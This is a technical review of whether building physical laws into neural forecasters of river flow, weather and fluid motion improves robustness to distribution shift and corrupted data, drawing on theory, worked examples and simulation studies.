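# Do physical constraints make neural forecasters more robust to distribution shift and corrupted data?

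## What is being compared and how robustness is measured

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts the future states of a system from its past states and from outside inputs such as the weather. The network has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the predictions come close to a record of what happened. Neural forecasters now predict weather, river flow, epidemics and the motion of fluids. They compete with process-based models, which contain no neural network and use explicit equations for processes such as soil filling with rain, snow melting and air moving.

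Ordinary training does not make a neural network obey physical laws, so one fitted only to river records may predict more water than fell as rain. Many researchers therefore build physical laws into their networks, hoping that the forecasts will hold up better under distribution shift (conditions that differ from those in training) and data corruption (noise, gaps or bias). Oladyshkin (2026), in *Physics-Aware Learning for Environmental Systems*, gives the usual reasoning that unconstrained models break physical principles and extrapolate poorly, and that restricting the functions a network can learn makes it steadier. This is plausible, but the abstract gives no data to support it.

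### From one step to a long forecast

The standard network for predicting tomorrow's flow at a river gauge is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with a learned memory. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025), in *How to deal w___ missing input data*, train one on 531 river basins in the United States. Its inputs are 15 daily weather series, including rain, sunshine and temperature, over the previous 365 days, and 26 fixed facts about the basin. They train on 1999 to 2008, tune on 1980 to 1989 and report scores only for 1989 to 1999.

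This network takes measured weather as input every day, never its own flow predictions. Most weather and fluid forecasters instead learn a one-step forecast, from the present state to the next, and produce longer forecasts by rollout, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. A weather network with a six-hour step needs forty passes for a ten-day forecast.

Skill at one step does not guarantee skill over forty. In training the network receives the true history, and in a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong outputs, a mismatch that, as *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (2026) explains, one-step scores can hide. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, write the error after each step as approximately

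error now = new one-step error + J × error before

where J measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in its input. Suppose every step adds one unit of error. If J is 1, fifty steps give an error of 50. If J is 1.1, they give about 1,160. One-step training works only on the first term. There are remedies that involve no physics at all. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, describes two: training over several rollout steps at once, and adding a little noise to the training inputs.

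### Where physics can enter

A basin's water budget will serve as the example. Over any period, rain equals evaporation plus river flow plus the change in stored water:

P = E + Q + ΔS

If 10 mm of rain falls and a network predicts 3 mm of evaporation, 6 mm of flow and 2 mm of added storage, the total is 11 mm, 1 mm more water than fell.

The loss is the most popular place to intervene. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and a modeller can add a penalty for the missing or surplus water:

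loss = data error + λ × (P − E − Q − ΔS)²

The weight λ sets how heavily the law counts relative to the data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents physics-informed neural networks, the best-known family of this type, in the same form, with a differential equation in place of the water budget. The constraint is soft. The penalty acts only during training, and *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* (2024) stresses that nothing guarantees that the network obeys the law afterwards. *Process-Informed Neural Networks* (Wesselkamp, Moser and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that penalises distance from a process-based model's predictions, which pulls the network towards that model's mistakes as well as its physics.

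Another option is to leave the network alone and repair its output. Projection replaces the prediction ŷ with the nearest output that obeys the law c:

corrected output = the y that minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² subject to c(x, y) = 0

In the example, projection takes a third of a millimetre off each of the three numbers. When the law is linear in the outputs, one such correction is exact. For nonlinear laws, *ENFORCE* (Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, 2025) repeats an approximate correction until the violation falls below a chosen tolerance, which works if the first guess is good enough. Completion is simpler. The network predicts evaporation and storage, and subtraction gives the flow, here 5 mm. Both methods are hard constraints, since every output satisfies the law. Constraints can also have intermediate strengths. In *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*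 (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026), the network learns how strictly to apply each law. On noisy simulated battery data, the constrained network violated the voltage law over a hundred times less than the unconstrained one, and the heat balance over ten thousand times less, but its point predictions were only about as accurate. A test therefore has to measure both how well forecasts satisfy the law and how accurate they are.

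The law can also sit inside the architecture. A network that keeps an explicit water store and updates it by

store tomorrow = store today + rain − evaporation − flow

cannot create water; the mass-conserving LSTM, which returns in the section on river records, works this way. Hamiltonian networks conserve a learned energy-like quantity, although *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) objects that most engineered systems lose energy to friction. Symmetry constraints have a formula of their own:

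f(shifted input) = shifted f(input)

so a storm moved 100 km east gives the same forecast moved 100 km east. Convolutional networks have this property for shifts, and other designs have it for rotations. Plain transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have none of it built in. Köhler leaves open whether enough data and model size make such structure unnecessary.

A hybrid model keeps the physical equations running and gives the network a part of the job. The network may supply the parameters or add a correction:

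ŷ = process model(x, parameters = network(x))  or  ŷ = process model(x) + network(x)

A physical core does not guarantee physically consistent output. In *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 37 automated physics tests for river models, a hybrid of this type produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain.

Physically transformed inputs leave both the network and its loss as they were. Warm air holds more water vapour, so specific humidity q drifts out of its old range as the climate warms. Relative humidity,

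RH = q / q at saturation

mostly stays between 0 and 1, and its distribution changes little. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) builds its method on transformations like this one.

Finally, a modeller can pre-train the network on simulations from a process-based model and then continue training on observations. This does not enforce any physical law, and physics from the simulations carries over only through the starting values of the weights. Fluid forecasters often train on simulated data alone, and Köhler points out that the network then learns the simulator's numerical errors along with its physics.

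These options differ in how strongly they constrain the model as well as in how they do it. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) builds traditional river models and neural networks from the same water-conserving units and treats them as points on a continuum of structural constraint. The preferred architecture was the same for both formulations in only 173 of 513 basins, but both needed the same number of internal states, one or two, in 386.

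### Changed conditions and bad data

The most familiar distribution shift is a new range of inputs, such as a storm bigger or a summer hotter than any in the training record. Another is a new region, such as a river without a gauge, where soil, slope and climate each look ordinary but their combination is unusual. The hardest is a regime change, in which the rule linking today's state to tomorrow's changes. *Position* (2026), which argues for bringing dynamical systems theory into forecasting, therefore separates this case from ordinary distribution shift. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll et al., 2026) calls prediction beyond the regimes seen in training "essentially unresolved" before proposing its own methods.

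Experiments often test forecast length and new states together. Köhler notes that a long rollout tends to push a network into states unlike its training data, so a test of forecast length also tests how the network handles those states.

Whether an event is out-of-distribution also depends on the training set. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* that if a network is trained on hundreds of rivers, some of them very wet, its training data probably include a storm as large as the one that breaks a dry basin's record. But no dataset covers every possible condition. Li and colleagues divide each of six quantities that describe a basin into ten bins, which gives a million combinations, and forty years of daily data can cover at most 1.5% of them. This figure overstates the gap because many of the combinations,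 such as deep snow in a heatwave, never occur in nature, but the data still miss some conditions that could occur.

Data corruption can affect the training record, the inputs at forecast time, or both. Random noise scatters measurements around the true value and partly averages out, but systematic bias persists. A rain gauge that reads 10% low does so every day, so the measurements don't satisfy the water budget even though the real river does. Data can also be missing for a single day, for months when a weather product stops, or for regions that a product doesn't cover. Even one missing day matters for a river LSTM with a 365-day input window, because a network that can't handle gaps can't produce a forecast until that day leaves the window a year later. Gauch and colleagues handle gaps without any physics, for instance by replacing the missing value with a zero and a flag, but skill still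 falls as the gaps grow.

### Scoring a forecast

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between forecast and observation. It has awkward units and depends on the size of the river, so hydrologists usually report the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the forecast with the dullest possible rival, a constant prediction of the average flow:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances of the observations from their mean)

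A perfect forecast scores 1, the constant prediction scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Here are five days on an invented river with a mean flow of 5 cubic metres per second:

| Day | Observed flow | Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 25 | 23 | 10 | 40 |

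The MSE is 10/5 = 2, and the NSE is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. That score is at the threshold for "very good" in a widely cited guideline, even though the forecast missed the flood peak by 30%. In a ten-year record with similar day-to-day variation, the same miss would lower the NSE by less than a thousandth. A test of robustness to floods therefore has to score the floods separately.

A model can also have a high NSE while violating conservation of mass. Li and colleagues fitted two simple river models to the same synthetic record. The one that conserves water scored 0.97, and the one that loses 15% of it scored 0.93.

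Robustness can mean either a small drop in accuracy under a shift or high accuracy after it. If a constrained network's NSE falls from 0.70 to 0.65 under a shift while an unconstrained network's falls from 0.85 to 0.72, the constrained network loses less, but the unconstrained one still gives the better forecast. Papers that report only the drop can make the worse forecaster look more robust.

### What a fair test needs

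The constrained and unconstrained networks should have the same training data and inputs. If only the constrained network receives soil maps, for example, any difference in robustness could come from the maps rather than the constraint.

The unconstrained network used for comparison must also be well trained, and often it isn't. Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers on river LSTMs and found that 122 trained on individual basins, although these networks do best when they train on many. Single-basin training does the most harm at high flows. Once trained, an LSTM of the usual design has a maximum flow it can predict, whatever the input. Across the 531 basins, more than 6,300 observed daily flows in the test years exceeded the maximums of the single-basin networks, but only 10 exceeded the maximum of one network trained on all the basins. A physical constraint could therefore easily seem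 to improve a single-basin network's predictions of extremes when more data would have done the same. Kratzert and colleagues call beating badly trained networks trivial, and wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every attempt to add physics to a properly trained river LSTM had lowered its performance. Their claim concerns general skill, so a constraint could still improve forecasts on rare days while making them slightly worse on ordinary ones.

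Weak baselines are common elsewhere too. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat standard numerical methods on fluid equations, and found that 60 had compared against a weak baseline.

Comparisons also need to account for chance. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design can behave differently. Kratzert and colleagues therefore train ten copies of each network. Li and colleagues tested five snapshots from the training of one water-conserving network, and the number of failed physics tests ranged from 2 to 6. A gap of that size between a constrained and an unconstrained network is weak evidence of a real difference if each was trained only once. Results can also depend on the weather record used for testing. A deliberately broken model that caps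 daily runoff at 25 mm passed Li and colleagues' extreme-rain test in 4 of 10 randomly generated records.

Researchers should also define the distribution shift before they see any results. Otherwise they can try several definitions of "extreme" and report the one that favours their method. The choice of reference solution can also bias tests on simulated systems. Köhler warns that when one numerical solver supplies both the training data and the reference solution, the test cannot distinguish a network that has learned the physics from one that has copied the solver's errors.

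The last type of comparison is the ablation, which compares a model with the same model after one component has been removed. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019) compares one type of network with no constraint, with a penalty in the loss, and with fixed layers that complete the output so that it obeys the physical law. Any difference in robustness between these versions would have few likely causes other than the constraint.

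Without that step, it is easy to misread a comparison between a neural network and a pure process-based model. If the process-based model holds up better in a record flood, that helps anyone choosing a flood model, but it does not show that constraining the network would help. The two differ in many ways, including the number of adjustable parameters, how modellers fitted them, and dozens of specific equations for soil, snow and groundwater. A conservation law gives the network only a small part of the physics in those equations. One of the deliberately broken models in the tests by Li and colleagues balances its water budget perfectly by setting storage to whatever value is needed, even when that value is physically impossible.

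Wesselkamp and colleagues used a small simulation to make these comparisons separately. They generated predator and prey populations from known equations, then fitted three models to only nine observations of the prey: a process-based model, a plain network, and a hybrid that adds a network's correction to the process-based model. They repeated this with a simplified feeding equation in the process-based model, and again with noise on the data. In every case, the hybrid beat the plain network and lost to the process-based model. By construction, the process-based model was close to the equations that generated the data, an advantage that few models of real rivers or atmospheres have.

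## What theory predicts

The theoretical case for physical constraints is strongest when data is scarce, as in the predator-prey simulation of Wesselkamp and colleagues, where a hybrid trained on only nine observations beat the plain network. Most of the proofs are about scarce data, and only a few results apply to distribution shift.

### Fewer functions to choose from

Training searches a large set of functions for one that fits the data. If the record is short and noisy, many functions fit about equally well, and the one that training finds depends on the particular sample. Variance is the error that comes from this dependence. Bias is the error that remains when the set contains no function close to the true one. Enforcing a law that the real system obeys removes only functions that break the law, so it reduces variance without increasing bias. Strictly enforcing a false law also removes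 the true function, and more data can't correct the resulting error.

Linear regression makes this exact. Take a model with d adjustable weights, n independent training examples with normally distributed inputs, and noise of variance σ². Its expected squared error, beyond the noise itself, is

σ² × d / (n − d − 1)

A true constraint that leaves only d₀ weights free replaces d with d₀ in the error formula. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) shows this for symmetry constraints. The constraint matters less as the training record grows. With 100 examples, reducing the free weights from 20 to 5 lowers the error from 0.25σ² to 0.05σ². With 10,000 examples, it lowers the error from 0.0020σ² to 0.0005σ², and both are far smaller than the noise.

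*Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (Koshizuka and Sato, 2025) extends the argument to nonlinear differential equations, though its models are still linear in the weights. Its upper bound on the error depends mainly on the dimension of the set of weights that satisfy the equation, and hardly at all on the total number of weights. Because it bounds the error in the weights, it also bounds the prediction error at any point in the domain, including points that were rare in training. But the theorem assumes that the training inputs already determine every combination of weights, and that assumption fails when whole types of conditions are missing from the training data.

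### How fast a physics penalty speeds up learning

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, analysed the soft constraint. Their estimator is the function f that minimises

data error + λ × (size and roughness of f) + μ × (violation of the law)

For linear differential laws, such as the wave equation, training a model with a penalty for violating the law provably amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts at a new point by comparing it with the training examples. The law changes how similarity between points is measured. Kernel theory then gives the rate at which the error falls as data accumulate, which is never slower than the standard rate for smooth functions.

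Doumèche and colleagues worked out one simple case in full, with a single input and the law f′ = 0, which holds only for constant functions. If the law is exact, the error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If it is only approximately true, the error falls as n^(−2/3), multiplied by the size of the violation (both up to logarithmic factors). A hundred times more data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 100 in the exact case and about 22 in the approximate one. In simulations with 10 to 10,000 examples, the fitted exponents were −1.02 when the truth was the constant 1, and −0.77 when it was 1 + 0.1|x|. So a slightly wrong law does little harm if μ, the weight on the law, has the right value. That value depends on how wrong the law is, which is unknown in advance, so they suggest choosing it by testing on held-out data.

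The proof applies to the exact minimiser, which gradient descent on a neural network may never reach. A follow-up paper, *Physics-informed kernel learning* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024), computes an approximation to the kernel estimator directly and finds that it can be both more accurate and faster to compute than physics-informed neural networks. Some of the weakness of soft constraints in practice may therefore come from training rather than from the penalty.

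These results assume independent examples, but in a forecasting record each state depends on the one before. In *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025) prove a similar speed-up for learning a one-step forecast from a single trajectory, once the record is long enough. Their proof requires the law to be linear and elliptic, as it is for steady diffusion but not for waves, and the true one-step map to have at least twice as many derivatives as the system has state variables. For functions that smooth, the error without physics already falls at least as fast as T^(−0.8), where T is the number of time steps, compared with 1/T with an accurate law. Leaving constants aside, an accurate law would make the error at most about six times smaller at 10,000 steps.

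Scampicchio and colleagues also trained small networks on a simulated unicycle robot, with and without a penalty for sliding sideways. Over 20 runs, the error fell as T^(−1.09) with the penalty and T^(−0.68) without it, and both networks ended up accurate.

Neither theorem covers a shifted test distribution, since both average the error over the distribution that produced the training data. They do imply a limit for mild shifts, because if no condition is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average error can grow by at most a factor of C. For example, if floods make up 1% of training days and 5% of later days, and nothing else changes, the average error rises at most fivefold. A network that had a smaller upper bound on its error before the shift still has a smaller one after it. For a flood larger than any in the record, C is infinite, so the theorems give no guarantee.

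### Symmetry

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that a symmetry constraint gives a strict improvement. Any forecaster f splits into a symmetric part, which is the average of its forecasts over all transformed copies of the input (each transformed back), and a remainder. If the truth is symmetric, and transformed inputs are as likely as the originals, then

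error of f − error of its symmetric part = average squared size of the remainder

The right side is positive unless f is already symmetric. This holds for any forecaster, including a neural network. For linear regression they also calculated the average gain, which is

σ² × (number of weight directions the symmetry rules out) / (n − d − 1)

With 100 examples and 20 weights, a mirror symmetry in one input rules out one direction in weight space and lowers the expected test error by 0.013σ², where σ² is the noise variance. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the symmetry rules out 19 directions and lowers the error by 0.24σ².

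Elesedy and Zaidi draw their test data from the training distribution, but symmetry also protects against one type of shift. If the truth has the same symmetry as the forecaster, the forecaster's error on a storm moved to a new place equals its error on the original, even if the training data had no storms there. This protection fails where the true symmetry breaks, as it may when a storm moved 100 km meets a mountain range. It also doesn't cover warming, because no shift or rotation turns today's climate into a warmer one. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) quantifies the error that a wrong symmetry forces on a model, and Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, study the case where a symmetry holds only approximately.

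The assumption that transformed inputs are as likely as the originals is harder to satisfy than it sounds. In an invented example where it fails, a river's flow depends on rain, and by symmetry it doesn't matter whether the wind blows from the east or the west. But in the 103 days of training data, wet days nearly always came with west wind, and the correlation between rain and wind is 0.99. The middle column below shows the errors given by the formulas of Lawrence and colleagues. The right column uses the same algebra for a later period in which wind and rain are unrelated. Errors are in units of the noise variance.

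| Model | Error, training conditions | Error, wind and rain unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Symmetry imposed after training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Symmetry imposed during training | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Since rain and west wind arrive together, the unconstrained model can't separate their effects. It may attribute half of the rain's effect to the wind and still forecast well. If a modeller then deletes the wind term, the rain term has the wrong weight, and the error rises 25-fold even though the symmetry is true. When wind and rain stop arriving together, the unconstrained model's error rises 50-fold, while the model that never used wind is unaffected. The gain from constraining the model during training is modest in familiar conditions and a hundredfold after the shift, so a comparison on ordinary test data would miss nearly all of it.

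This example has far more data points than weights, whereas neural networks usually have more weights than data points. Lawrence and colleagues prove that when weights outnumber data points, a symmetry constraint can raise the error on ordinary test data, even if the true relationship is symmetric, because the inputs it excludes can be useful stand-ins for the right ones. In their experiments on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes that mostly appear in a standard orientation, an unconstrained network classified 78% of the test shapes correctly and a rotation-symmetric one 60%. On randomly rotated shapes the unconstrained network fell to 17%, while the symmetric network's design keeps its answers the same under rotation. On two collections of molecules that are also strongly aligned, symmetry mostly helped or did no harm, even on ordinary test data. How much accuracy the constraint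 loses therefore depends on whether orientation carries information about the answer.

### Correcting the output

Projection, which replaces a forecast with the nearest one that obeys the law, has the simplest guarantee. Let u* be the true outputs, û the forecast, and a·u* = b the law, where the vector a holds the weight of each output in the total b. The correction is

corrected forecast = û − a × (a·û − b) / ‖a‖²

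Write e = û − u* for the error. Since a·u* = b, the violation a·û − b equals a·e, and the new error is

e − a × (a·e) / ‖a‖²

This is the old error without its component along a. The rest is perpendicular to a, so by Pythagoras

new squared error = ‖e‖² − (a·e)² / ‖a‖²

The subtracted term is never negative, so projection never raises the squared error. The derivation doesn't depend on the training data, so the guarantee holds for any forecast in any conditions, including a record flood, as long as the law still holds and b is correct. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) gives the formula for several linear laws at once. Statisticians use the same method to make forecasts at different levels of a hierarchy add up, and *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) credits the corresponding theorem to Wickramasuriya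 (2021).

If the modeller's value of b is wrong by d, projection moves the forecast to the wrong total, and the error along a now depends on d:

new squared error = ‖e‖² − (a·e)² / ‖a‖² + d² / ‖a‖²

Projection then helps only if the forecast's violation of the true total, |a·û − b|, exceeds |d|. Suppose two water stores truly hold 6 and 4 mm, and the forecast is 7.5 and 4.5 mm. The squared error is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, and the violation is 12 − 10 = 2 mm.

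| Total used for the correction | Corrected forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | (5.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| 10 (true) | (6.5, 3.5) | 0.5 |
| 12 | (7.5, 4.5) | 2.5 |
| 13 | (8, 5) | 5 |

Any total between 8 and 12 improves the forecast, but a total of 13 doubles the error. A modeller who uses 13 sees a mismatch of only 1 mm, so a small apparent violation doesn't show that the correction is safe. Rain gauges often have errors of this type. The section on noisy, missing and biased data covers their measured effects.

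When b is uncertain, the modeller can apply part of the correction instead of all of it. Suppose the forecast total is typically off by 2 and the measured total by 3, with independent errors that average zero. The best fraction is 2² / (2² + 3²), or about 31%. The expected squared error along a is then 1.4, compared with 2 for no correction and 4.5 for a full one. The network of Marsh and colleagues works in the same way, learning how strictly to enforce each law. It learned a tolerance of about 0.00001 for the voltage law and 0.14 for the heat balance, a difference they attribute to measurement noise. But the heat-balance value is almost identical to the one they assumed before training, so the data apparently had little influence on it. Partial correction doesn't remove a constant bias either.

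Even with the right total, the guarantee covers only the sum of squared errors. If the true values are (6, 4) and the forecast is (8, 4), the second store is exactly right. Projection gives (7, 3), which halves the squared error from 4 to 2 but makes the second store wrong by 1 mm. If the second value is river flow, projection has made the flood forecast worse.

Projection is less safe when the constraint is curved, because it can increase the error. Suppose a law fixes the wind speed at 5 m/s and the true wind blows towards the east. A forecast of 0.5 m/s towards the west has an error of 5.5 m/s. Projection moves it to the nearest wind with the right speed, which is 5 m/s towards the west, and the error grows to 10 m/s. In this example, projection always improves a forecast that is too fast but may worsen one that is too slow. *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) proves that projection reduces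 the error under certain geometric conditions. Its simulations show that only some forecasts meet these conditions, and fewer do when the constraint is strongly curved.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) warns that projecting only at test time may reduce accuracy, and recommends including the projection in training. For a linear law with a correct total, test-time projection can't do worse than the raw forecast, but it may do worse than a network trained with the projection. The proof also covers only a single step, and in a rollout the network may amplify the remaining error. Experiments are needed to determine whether the correction helps over many steps, and the next section reports tests on simulated flows.

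### Laws that leave the answer open

A law helps outside the data only if the law and the data together determine what happens there. Suppose n training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the observations have noise variance σ², and the forecast is for x = 5. If the law requires a constant function, the forecast is the average of the observations, and its expected squared error is σ²/n everywhere. If the law allows any straight line, the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance, and the expected squared error is about (1 + 3x²) × σ²/n. This is 76σ²/n at x = 5, compared with an average of 2σ²/n inside the training range. Without any law, the error at x = 5 can be arbitrarily large.

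Small mistakes in the law grow in the same way. In the second simulation of Doumèche and colleagues, the truth is 1 + 0.1|x|. The best constant between −1 and 1 is 1.05, which is off by at most 0.05 there. At x = 5, the truth is 1.5, so the constant is off by 0.45. A test inside the training range would not reveal this larger error.

Conservation of a total is a much weaker law than either of these. In Koshizuka and Sato's analysis of linear laws, each independent condition removes one dimension from the space of allowed weights. Conserving a single total therefore reduces a model with 1,000 weights to 999 dimensions, so the gain from lower variance is negligible. If all grid cells have equal weight, projecting a forecast onto a global total subtracts the average error from every cell and leaves the pattern of errors unchanged. This works well when a network's temperatures all drift upwards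 together, but does nothing to correct a storm in the wrong place.

A river basin's water budget rules out a flow greater than the rain plus the water already stored, but it doesn't determine how much of that water reaches the river, which a flood forecast needs. Suppose the largest storm in training brought 100 mm of rain, and two networks that conserve water exactly agree on every storm up to that size. For a 200 mm storm, one could predict that 180 mm reaches the river and 20 mm is stored, while the other predicts 80 mm and 120 mm. A law for how soil fills and drains would narrow the range of possible forecasts, but modellers are much less sure of such laws than of the water budget.

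### What the network in a hybrid can absorb

A hybrid contains this more detailed physics, so it could in principle extrapolate better than a network that only conserves a total. This depends on how training divides the work between the equations and the network. Suppose a store S truly drains at 0.3 × S per day, and the hybrid is

outflow = k × S + network(S)

In training, S stays between 0 and 100 mm. The hybrid fits perfectly with k = 0.3 and a network that always outputs zero, and equally well with k = 0.1 and a network that has learned 0.2 × S. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable because the data can't distinguish the two solutions. At S = 300 mm, the true outflow is 90 mm. The first hybrid predicts 90 mm if its network stays at zero. The second predicts 30 + 20 = 50 mm if its network levels off at 20 mm, its largest output in training. Both hybrids include the physical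 equation, but in the second the network has learned two thirds of the relationship that the equation was meant to represent.

If a hybrid adds a network's output to an equation and the network can approximate any function, the network can compensate for any wrong parameter by learning the difference between the right equation and the wrong one. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a hybrid of this form and assumes that its network can approximate any function. Hybrids in which the network supplies the parameters have a similar problem, because if k can change every day, setting k = outflow / S reproduces any flow.

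One remedy is to penalise the size of the network's contribution, so that the equations explain as much as they can. In the example this recovers k = 0.3. But if the store also loses 0.001 × S² through a process missing from the equations, the network's contribution is smallest at k = 0.375, because k absorbs part of the missing process. The penalty gives a single value of k, which is correct only if the missing process doesn't resemble the known one.

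This is one reason there are few theorems about hybrids. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* proves that its hybrid and a soft-constrained network can represent the same trajectories to any accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover how hard either model is to train or how much data it needs. The claim that the hybrid generalises better is a conjecture, which the paper supports with experiments but doesn't prove. The conjectured benefit is largest when the known equations account for much of the dynamics, the unknown part is simple, and data are sparse.

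The conjecture compares hybrids with soft-constrained networks, so it doesn't predict the hybrid's win over the plain network in the predator-prey simulation. It rests on the argument that a simpler function is easier to learn, and that argument again concerns test data from the training distribution. The paper also warns that seriously wrong equations can make the unknown part harder to learn.

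## Controlled tests on simulated flows

The theorems don't settle what a constraint does over a long rollout, or under a shift larger than they allow for. These effects are easiest to test in simulation, where the experimenter picks the equations, solves them numerically, trains networks on some of the solutions and tests them on others that differ in a known way. Many of these tests use the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and its own momentum. If the fluid is incompressible, as much of it must flow into every small region as flows out, a law called zero divergence.

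### Symmetry and conservation on the same flows

Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, trained one network design with and without each type of constraint. Their base network is a U-Net, which processes a flow at several resolutions and already has symmetry under spatial shifts because it is convolutional. They added symmetry under quarter turns and mirror reflections, and adjusted each network's width to keep the number of weights about equal.

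They imposed conservation as a hard constraint. For water in a closed basin, they subtracted the average from the predicted change in surface height, so the total volume couldn't change. For an incompressible fluid, the network predicted a single quantity at the corners of the grid cells. The velocities were calculated from the differences in that quantity between corners, so the flow always had zero divergence.

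The basin data came from 50 simulations of 50 hours each, in steps of five minutes. Each began with still water whose surface was raised by 10 cm in a square patch of random size and position. The networks predicted only the surface height, and the simulator's formula then gave the velocities, so even the "unconstrained" network relied partly on the equations. The second system was decaying turbulence, a swirling flow whose small eddies merge into larger ones. It had 100 training simulations. The scores below are root mean squared errors divided by the typical size of the true values.

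| Constraint added | Basin, 1 hour | Basin, 25 hours | Turbulence, 60 s | Turbulence, 60 s, with turned and mirrored training copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | diverged | 3.32 | 1.59 |
| Conservation | 0.10 | diverged | 1.71 | 1.38 |
| Turns and reflections | 0.045 | diverged | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| Both | 0.032 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

"Diverged" means that some rollouts grew without bound. In the basin, enforcing symmetry cut the one-hour error by two thirds, while enforcing conservation cut it by less than a third. At 25 hours, only the network with both constraints was still usable. The network with conservation alone kept the volume of water exactly right but still diverged. Conserving volume keeps the average height constant, but the peaks can keep growing as long as the troughs deepen to match.

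On the usual definition of the turbulence score, a forecast of no motion would score 1, and every network in the table did worse. By 60 seconds none of them was still tracking individual eddies, so the scores mostly measure how erratic the forecasts had become. Huang and Greenberg therefore also compared how the energy was divided among eddies of different sizes, and there too the doubly constrained network came closest to the simulator. That matters for long-run statistics, but it doesn't help predict where a particular eddy will be.

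The last column is the most useful for choosing a method. Training the unconstrained network on randomly turned and mirrored copies of the data closed about four fifths of the gap to the doubly constrained one. It also trained faster, since the symmetric networks took about three and a half times as long. The other standard remedy is to compute the training loss after two rollout steps. According to the paper's text, this improved the unconstrained network, but the published scores show its error at 60 seconds rising from 3.3 to 12.0. The doubly constrained network did improve, to 1.06. The error bars describe the spread over 20 or 30 starting states, not over repeated training runs, so small gaps in the table could be due to chance.

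Huang and Greenberg then changed the starting conditions. In the basin, they raised an L-shaped patch instead of a square. They started the turbulence from flow whose strongest pattern repeats 8 times across the domain instead of 10, so its eddies were slightly larger. The doubly constrained network was the most accurate in both cases and held up better in rollouts longer than the training simulations. Both new starting conditions are mild shifts. An L has the same straight edges as a square, and the training runs probably already contained larger eddies, because eddies merge as turbulence decays.

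With small networks of 100,000 weights, the advantage of the doubly constrained network grew as the number of training simulations rose from 100 to 760. This goes against the theory for linear regression, in which a constraint matters less as the training data grow. A likely reason is that a network this small can't use the additional data to learn the symmetry. When Huang and Greenberg varied the size of the network, the relative advantage was greatest for the smallest one. They accept that large enough networks with enough data might learn the constraints without having them built in.

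### Exact and inexact corrections

Huang and Greenberg built physical laws into the output layer. A less demanding option is to correct each forecast before feeding it back into the model. *Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* (Kim, 2026) tested when this works.

The favourable case is a periodic domain, where fluid that leaves on the right re-enters on the left, because the modeller can split the velocity into waves and remove the part of each wave that compresses the fluid. This is an exact projection onto a linear law, so by the guarantee in the previous section it can't increase the squared error. Kim's base network was a Fourier neural operator, which does part of its computation on waves instead of grid cells.

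| Method | Squared error, one step | Squared error, step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Projection added post hoc | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Projection inside the rollout | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Soft constraint | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

Projection inside the rollout cut the final squared error about 175-fold, or about 13-fold in units of velocity. The size of the gain depends on how unevenly the uncorrected network's errors were distributed. In two dimensions, each wave has one component that compresses the fluid and one that doesn't. Errors with no preferred direction would split evenly between them, and projection, which removes the compressing component, would halve the squared error. Post hoc projection instead cut the one-step squared error 37-fold. If the same trained weights produced the scores with and without projection, about 97% of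 the network's squared error was in the compressing component. A network with more evenly spread errors would gain far less.

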